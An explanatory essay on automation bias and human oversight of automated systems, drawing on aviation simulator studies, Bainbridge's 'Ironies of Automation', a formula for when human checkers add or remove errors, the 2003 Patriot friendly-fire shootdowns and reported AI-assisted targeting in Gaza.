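# Automation bias and meaningful human control over algorithmic processes

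## What automation bias is, and the worry that people become cogs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists began measuring it in simulated cockpits in the early 1990s, and researchers have since reported it among doctors, police officers and missile crews. For example, a loan officer at a bank uses scoring software that proposes a decision on each application, which she can confirm or change. She has been working since the morning and has confirmed all thirty-nine proposals so far. The fortieth applicant runs a small business whose income varies for legitimate reasons. The software rates the applicant a high risk and proposes refusal. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, and she knows that the software's training data included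 few people who earn this way. But the software has a good record, so she confirms the refusal.

Apart from the number of files, this case comes from *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026). They use it to answer a sceptic who holds that a person unsure of her own judgement acts sensibly and without bias when she relies on a machine that has served her well. In their version, the officer is unsure and rates her confidence at two out of four. They still call her decision biased if it proves wrong, because she disregarded a specific reason to trust the software less in this case.

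### Two kinds of error, and what does not count as bias

The refusal is a commission error, because the officer acted on a wrong recommendation. If the software had failed to flag a forged bank statement and she had missed the forgery as a result, that would be an omission error. Both terms come from research on pilots. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka adds that people make commission errors either by never looking at the other evidence or by looking at it and following the machine anyway.

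Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias. The weak form is a kind of negligence. The strong form is odder, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that makes it hard to dismiss. Players in a trust game studied a partner's record, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

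Saving effort and trusting AI too much both seem to contribute to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

Much deference to machines is not bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use the word only if the person could realistically have found and recognised the contrary evidence, given the expertise the job requires. An operator with an impossible workload does not meet that condition. They also exclude deference under institutional pressure, because it comes from the incentives people face, regardless of what they think of the machine. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment tools were not particularly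 reliable but preferred to use them anyway because the tools lowered the professional risk of a decision. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly object that the term "over-reliance" suggests the fault lies in the user's attitude, which leads organisations to respond with training and leave other causes unaddressed.

To isolate the bias, researchers therefore need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the usual method, which is to count the cases in which someone first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. This method captures commission errors but misses problems that nobody noticed because no alarm went off.

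For those, the more useful idea is automation complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people are handling several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It overlaps largely with weak automation bias, and the exact boundary between them matters little.

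A person's place in the process matters more. The loan officer is a human in the loop because no decision takes effect until she approves it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts on its own, and can intervene. Human oversight covers both arrangements and any other way people monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. Software developers are now often in the loop of an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. An agent may request permission many times, and the person pays less attention to the requests as their number grows, which is known as approval fatigue.

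### Bainbridge's ironies

The loan officer makes forty decisions a day, but the people who interested Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, make hardly any until something breaks. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that by an irony she meant a solution that makes the problem worse.

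Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes control when it fails.

Taking control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Diagnosis suffers in the same way, because people recall knowledge that they use often and build it up only by acting and seeing the result. Losing a skill by leaving its exercise to a machine is called deskilling.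 A deskilled operator has to take over when the process is already going wrong and requires more skill than usual.

Even an operator in full practice who had to step in suddenly would lack a current picture of the plant, because they would have had no time to build one. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

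Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

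Her most serious irony is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, no person can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether a result looks acceptable, and it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision.

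Later experiments support much of this. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty that operators of automated systems have in taking over manually when the automation fails. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system for a navigation task and then let it fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The most likely cause of the poorer grasp was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers, and the loss was smaller when operators kept more control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) then examined arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic. On deskilling, Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is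 only one study over a short period, but its result is consistent with what Bainbridge would expect.

The half-hour limit doesn't apply to the loan officer, since she gets a new file every few minutes. The problem of checking a better judge does apply, but in a milder form. Bainbridge's point holds for decisions that a programmer can fully specify, where the person has nothing to add, but the officer knows about a gap in the training data. A human check has a real chance of working when the person has evidence that the system lacks, but a much smaller chance when the person can only repeat the system's calculations more slowly.

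Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on simulators, and that automatic systems should "fail obviously". But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and practice costs money. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

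### When deferring is right

Even so, overriding machines more often can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a bank's software is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, while the officer would be right in 85 on her own. If she confirms everything, the bank makes 5 mistakes. If she always follows her own view, it makes 15. If she overrides the software ten times and corrects four of its mistakes, the other six overrides introduce new ones, and the total rises from 5 to 7. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides correct real errors. With software this accurate, she needs a stronger reason for each override than a feeling of unease.

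Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify, or could verify only by taking unreasonably long. In those cases, they write, human intervention might even do harm. Similarly, in Skitka's simulator experiments, students with an automated aid scored better overall than students without one, although they missed more of the events that the aid failed to flag.

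The opposite error is rejecting good advice. Researchers call it disuse, under-reliance or, when people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, algorithm aversion. It may be the more common mistake in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed teams who answered quiz questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not compare raw numbers of mistakes. Agreement on a wrong answer contributed heavily to both kinds of mistake. When one AI system backed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed help rose to 64.5%, and when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time.

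A study that reports only how often people followed bad advice can make a reviewer who rejects good and bad advice alike look careful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test of people who work with AI must score both catching errors and leaving correct output alone.

### The cog argument

So far the trouble has been one person and one machine. The wider worry is that whole workplaces fill up with people in the loan officer's position, who keep their formal authority but no longer steer what happens. Call this the cog argument. It runs as follows:

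1. Organisations use software that optimises measurable targets, such as cost, speed or predicted risk.
2. The people inside these organisations approve the software's outputs, carry them out, or supply it with data.
3. Most of the time these people defer to the software, or they cannot check it, or they cannot refuse it.
4. A person controls an outcome only if the outcome depends on that person's judgement.
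5. Therefore the formal authority of these people does not steer the outcome.

The first three premises are empirical, and whether they are true can vary between workplaces. The second premise applies to other workers as well as reviewers, such as a delivery driver who may take every instruction from an app. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, measure, reward, discipline or dismiss workers.

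The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which combines three different failings. People may defer to the algorithm, which is automation bias. They may be unable to check it, which is Bainbridge's problem. Or they may be unable to refuse it, which depends on how their organisation treats its staff. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example of this last failing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser who confirmed a wrong category under those conditions might have done so without trusting the algorithm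 at all, in which case training against automation bias would not have helped.

The fourth premise is a claim about what control means, so workplace data alone cannot establish it. It is also easy to misapply. An officer who confirms forty proposals in a row may be rubber-stamping them, but a perfectly alert officer would also confirm all forty if they were sound. The difference is whether she would have stopped a bad one. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence for the cog argument unless we also know how many proposals were wrong.

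Many people who write about these systems want meaningful human control, which requires more than dependence on someone's judgement. The control must shape the outcome and leave someone answerable for it. Philosophers have developed this idea into a theory with explicit conditions. Influence over the outcome and accountability for it are connected. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one. These feelings do not settle who was responsible, but an organisation that keeps a person in place mainly to have someone to hold to account should expect that person to disagree that they are responsible. A broader version of the argument, which draws on Hannah Arendt and John Danaher, concerns institutions that nobody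 inside them controls.

Whether the argument holds in a given case depends on whether the person could see the error, had the time and authority to act, and changed the outcome by acting. These criteria fairly closely follow the conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They argue that an overseer needs to know enough about the situation, be in charge of their own actions, and have real causal power over the system or its effects. The last condition rules out what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default.

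They add a fourth condition, fitting intentions, which the three questions leave out and which is the hardest to judge from a record of events. EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer can see that a refusal is wrong, have time and a working override, and still confirm it because her branch manager cares only about defaults.

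## Pilots in flight simulators: the first measurements of automation bias

A flight simulator is a good place to measure automation bias separately from workplace pressures, such as the need to please a manager. The experimenters also know which of the computer's messages are false because they wrote them. During the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran a series of simulator experiments with colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Some participants were professional pilots and others were undergraduates.

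### The false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who already flew aircraft with computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one of the failures they introduced. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display for engine faults falsely reported a fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could help them recognise an engine fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine.

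On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the right rule but did not apply it. When they had time to think, they also rejected a possible defense of the shutdown, that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine.

When pilots in the study explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but the simulator had not displayed. If an investigator asks a pilot after an incident whether they checked the other instruments, the pilot may therefore give an honest but wrong answer.

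We can't tell from the fire alert how many pilots would have made the same mistake without a computer. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. For a closer comparison, Skitka and her colleagues tested students on a simpler task.

### The same task with and without an aid

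Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Skitka describes a screen with four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, an aircraft crossed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever it passed a marked point. A third showed four gauges, and if a needle entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the right button before the gauge reset.

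The fourth part was for the automated aid, which announced these events and told the student what to do. Only half the students had the aid. The experimenters warned these students that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

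| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none possible |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. (One passage in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the averages work out to 59%.) The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

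The table shows why the aided students still did better overall despite these bad results. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events, about 2 fewer on the events it did not announce, and about 4 fewer on the events where it was wrong, for a net gain of 5. The aid failed on 12 events in 100. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, their advantage would have disappeared at about 20 failures in 100. This calculation assumes that all events are equally important, which would be a poor assumption on a real aircraft.

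The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith does not explain their errors. The aid gave correct notice 94% of the time and correct instructions equally often, but the students guessed about 81% and 82%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and students who thought that it failed more often made fewer. But they answered these questions after the flights, so the second correlation may only mean that students who checked the gauges noticed more of the aid's failures.

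### Whether people looked at the other instruments

Weak automation bias (not looking at the other evidence) and strong automation bias (looking at it but following the machine anyway) need different remedies, because a more visible gauge helps only with the first.

Skitka used written scenarios to try to find out whether people make commission errors because they don't check the gauges or because they trust the computer over them. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft and hearing a bang. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. When each choice was scored as +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges, the average was 0.01. Students generally followed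 the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check the gauges.

This is reasonable evidence against a general preference for computers, at least among students, but weaker evidence about the cockpit. The students had both readings in front of them, with a percentage attached to each, and nothing else to do. A pilot in an emergency has to find the second reading and judge its reliability from experience.

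Two further scenarios revealed a different cause, a preference for taking action. In one, a car's computer and gauges gave conflicting readings about whether the engine was overheating. The other involved a nuclear reactor. This time one source indicated a problem that required action, and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow the source that indicated a problem, even when it was somewhat less reliable. In the car scenario, they did this when they could stop in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. In the reactor scenario, the tendency was strongest when failing to shut down a faulty reactor could endanger the public. The false fire message also indicated a problem to pilots, so some of those shutdowns may have come from the same preference, and a false warning from an old-fashioned bell might have had a similar effect.

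### Steady reliability and divided attention

Omission errors are easier to explain, because people cannot weigh evidence they have not noticed. In their 1993 paper *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh examined why people stop noticing. Their 40 participants completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

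For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. A consistently poor routine also led to complacency, which high reliability alone cannot explain. It is more plausible that people settle on how much attention a system needs and stop revising that judgement while the system stays the same.

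When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very well, whether or not the routine was steady. This result limits how far human nature can explain the failures they missed. Bainbridge drew on studies of people watching displays where almost nothing happened, but these participants missed failures because they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on this in their 2010 review. They argued that automation complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people distribute attention. People who rely on an aid shift their attention to other work, which is usually sensible and causes problems only when the aid fails. This account also covers people who look at the contradicting instrument but do not take in what it shows, a possibility that Skitka's two explanations, not looking and discounting, leave out. It fits the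 finding that both experts and novices are susceptible, since experts' attention is limited too.

The attention account probably explains most omission errors and some commission errors. It is less good at explaining why some people clearly understood the contrary evidence and still deferred, as players in the trust game did after judging their partner unlikely to cooperate.

### A second crew member, training and accountability

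Airlines already put two people in the cockpit, which seems like a remedy for inattention. If each person independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs.

Two-person crews did not differ significantly from people working alone. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of 6 unannounced events (31%) and followed an average of 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions.

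The second student had a distraction, a sheet of 75 multiplication problems that simulated a co-pilot's other duties. Both students saw the same wrong instructions, so their mistakes were unlikely to be independent.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed 64% of the wrong ones. Students who learned that they *must* check followed 55%, which was not a significant improvement. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how they happen, and followed 43%. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and no form of training reduced omission errors. This fits the attention account fairly well, because an instruction reminds people that there is something to check, and they get no such reminder when the aid is silent. Skitka counted only these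 two kinds of error, so we do not know whether the third group also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. Even if feeling accountable does improve checking, an employer can impose accountability much more easily than it can create that feeling.

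### Checking an AI's suggestions at a desk

Most people who check AI output today are not pilots. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

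Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra work made people flag fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues report 68% accuracy with the extra work and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in their fuller statistical models. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had good reason to.

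Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, and the sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The design favoured them, since rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the sceptics' extra rejections would have reduced their accuracy far more.

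How often participants caught errors depended on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that could not be recognised without understanding the reporting rules. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so unlike Skitka's comparison, it cannot show how many of the missed errors people would have made by themselves.

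### When a checker makes things worse

A checker's value depends on three numbers. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the checker catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the checker wrongly overturns. The errors that remain are the ones the checker missed plus the ones the checker introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a checker catches 40% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The checker removes 40 and adds 9, which leaves 69, an error rate of 6.9%. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, there are 20 errors. The checker removes 8 and adds 9.8, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.18%.

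The checker helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if e is greater than f/(c + f), which is about 2.4% here. The same calculation applies to a doctor reading scans with AI or a developer approving an agent's commands, although the numbers will differ.

The formula assumes that overturning a wrong output produces a right one. This is always true of a yes-or-no decision, but someone who rejects a wrong emissions figure can enter another wrong one. If only three-quarters of the replacements were right, the checker would cut the 10% error rate to 7.9% instead of 6.9%.

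c may also fall as the system improves. A system that errs 2% of the time looks steady to almost anyone, and the 1993 experiment suggests that steadiness makes people with other work to do less likely to catch failures. If c fell to 20%, the final error rate would be 2.58%, and the checker would do more good than harm only if the system was wrong more than about 4.8% of the time.

A checker who increases the total number of errors may still be worth keeping, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose each of the system's own errors does ten times as much harm as an error the checker introduces. With the original checker and the 2% system, errors still rise from 20 to 21.8 per 1,000, but the total harm falls by about a third.

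## Missile crews and target lists: human control in military decisions

Like the checker in the last calculation, a missile crew can override a correct warning or accept a false one. A crew that makes the first mistake may die in the attack, and one that makes the second may shoot down its own side's aircraft. US Army crews made the second mistake twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq while operating Patriot, a system that uses radar and interceptor missiles against aircraft and ballistic missiles.

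Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a person "in the loop", because it fires only if someone authorises the launch, while its automatic mode fires unless a person "on the loop" stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His team's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the interception.

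### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Friendly aircraft automatically answer an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Tornado did not. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

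The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. The crew's second check, for an IFF reply, therefore partly repeated the first, which relied on the computer's symbol. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The other criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have.

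Better evidence existed, but the crew couldn't get it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Their only remaining check was to wait. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found that they had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was charged or disciplined.

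Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

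Automation bias does not describe this second case well. The director believed a false track, but he had not yet decided to shoot at it. He had forgotten, or never knew, what his order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight bias. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told the Washington Post that he did not hold "these young men responsible" (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

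### Why the inquiries looked beyond the crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US crews, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Two in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a system could have a tiny false alarm rate per flight and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases where it fired. The other nine engagements were all against ballistic missiles, so the anti-radiation missile warning seen by the crew that shot down the Tornado was false the only time a US crew fired on it. These figures leave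 out false alarms that crews correctly ignored, so they do not measure how good the crews were at catching errors.

Hawley blames automation bias, but he traces it to decisions other people had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", much like Bainbridge's picture of the control room. Hawley had set out many of these dangers in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

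Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how militaries buy and develop software. One of his other cases is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the same disaster as an example of too little trust in automation. They argue that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they are right, teaching crews to distrust their computers would prevent one kind of disaster but cause another.

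After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that campaign. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there would often have been too little time to ask permission. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the system's major actions, and the Army began to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that similar incidents still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not trained for. He would keep the automatic mode, because a person approving each shot could not keep up with a large missile attack. He is more scathing about the Pentagon's requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined and which in practice could mean little more than "a warm body at the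 system's control station".

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was about to hit them. People who draw up target lists seldom face such a deadline, but the best-known account of AI-assisted targeting describes a review that took less than a minute.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Common Dreams, the reporter, Yuval Abraham, had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces the central claims. Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why it had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source, who described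 the human role as often a "rubber stamp", reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. Officers reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's markings were errors. The Guardian, which had access to the same accounts, put the number of people marked at 37,000, according to UPI (2024).

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, it would contain 3,700 errors, though this doesn't mean that the army approved or attacked everyone on it. What the reviewer checked matters even more than the time spent, because checking that a target is male can only catch an error when the target is a woman. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass however carefully the officer looked, so c in the formula from the previous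 section would be close to zero for most errors.

The Israeli military denied the report. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a statement in which the military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people it could attack. The two sides therefore disagree about what the software does as well as how carefully people used it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the Israeli systems. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong.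 Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

These accounts differ a great deal, but automation bias is not the main problem in either. If +972 is right, officers skipped the checks because the army had allowed them to. In Kahn and colleagues' account, commanders had chosen how much uncertainty to tolerate.

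Other militaries have since moved in the same direction. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to identify targets. Before 2026, an Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. These figures don't measure how often commanders rejected a target. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each has about a hundredth of the time per target, unless the software takes over most of the checking.

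### West Point cadets and the general public

Few researchers have tested how readily soldiers defer to software. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) began with civilians, studying 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while people with a little experience were the most prone to over-rely on it. This tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

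In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In each of ten trials, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were also told whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The main comparison covered the AI's advice in the five easier trials, in which participants could see enough to check it.

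| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, out of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer when its advice was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, out of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that the cadets were no readier to accept correct advice. But the row is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Its percentages come from 516 trials by cadets and 1,592 by the public, which is roughly every easier trial with AI advice that the design would have produced. A participant who was right from the start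 and then received correct advice would count as having rejected it. The cadets were better at the task, so a larger share of their "rejections" was probably of this kind, and they may have been readier than the public to take good advice.

The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers, and a person who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. Some of the public's errors may therefore not be bias as Jovchevski and colleagues use the word. However, the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

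Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, which is a better sign of good judgement. Members of the public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials, respectively. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

The study does not establish that West Point's training caused any of this. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so participants lost nothing on average by ignoring it. The study could not test omission errors, because participants could only revise an answer after receiving advice. Every participant also saw the aircraft themselves, whereas the Patriot crew saw a symbol, and the military training those crews received had taught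 them to trust the computer.

### From a campaign phrase to the 2026 conference

Diplomats have argued about the same problem for over a decade, mostly in terms of "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more room for people to exercise that judgment before an attack, when they design or deploy a weapon. Neither phrase specifies what a person must know or be able to do. Philosophers have tried to specify this with two conditions called tracking and tracing.

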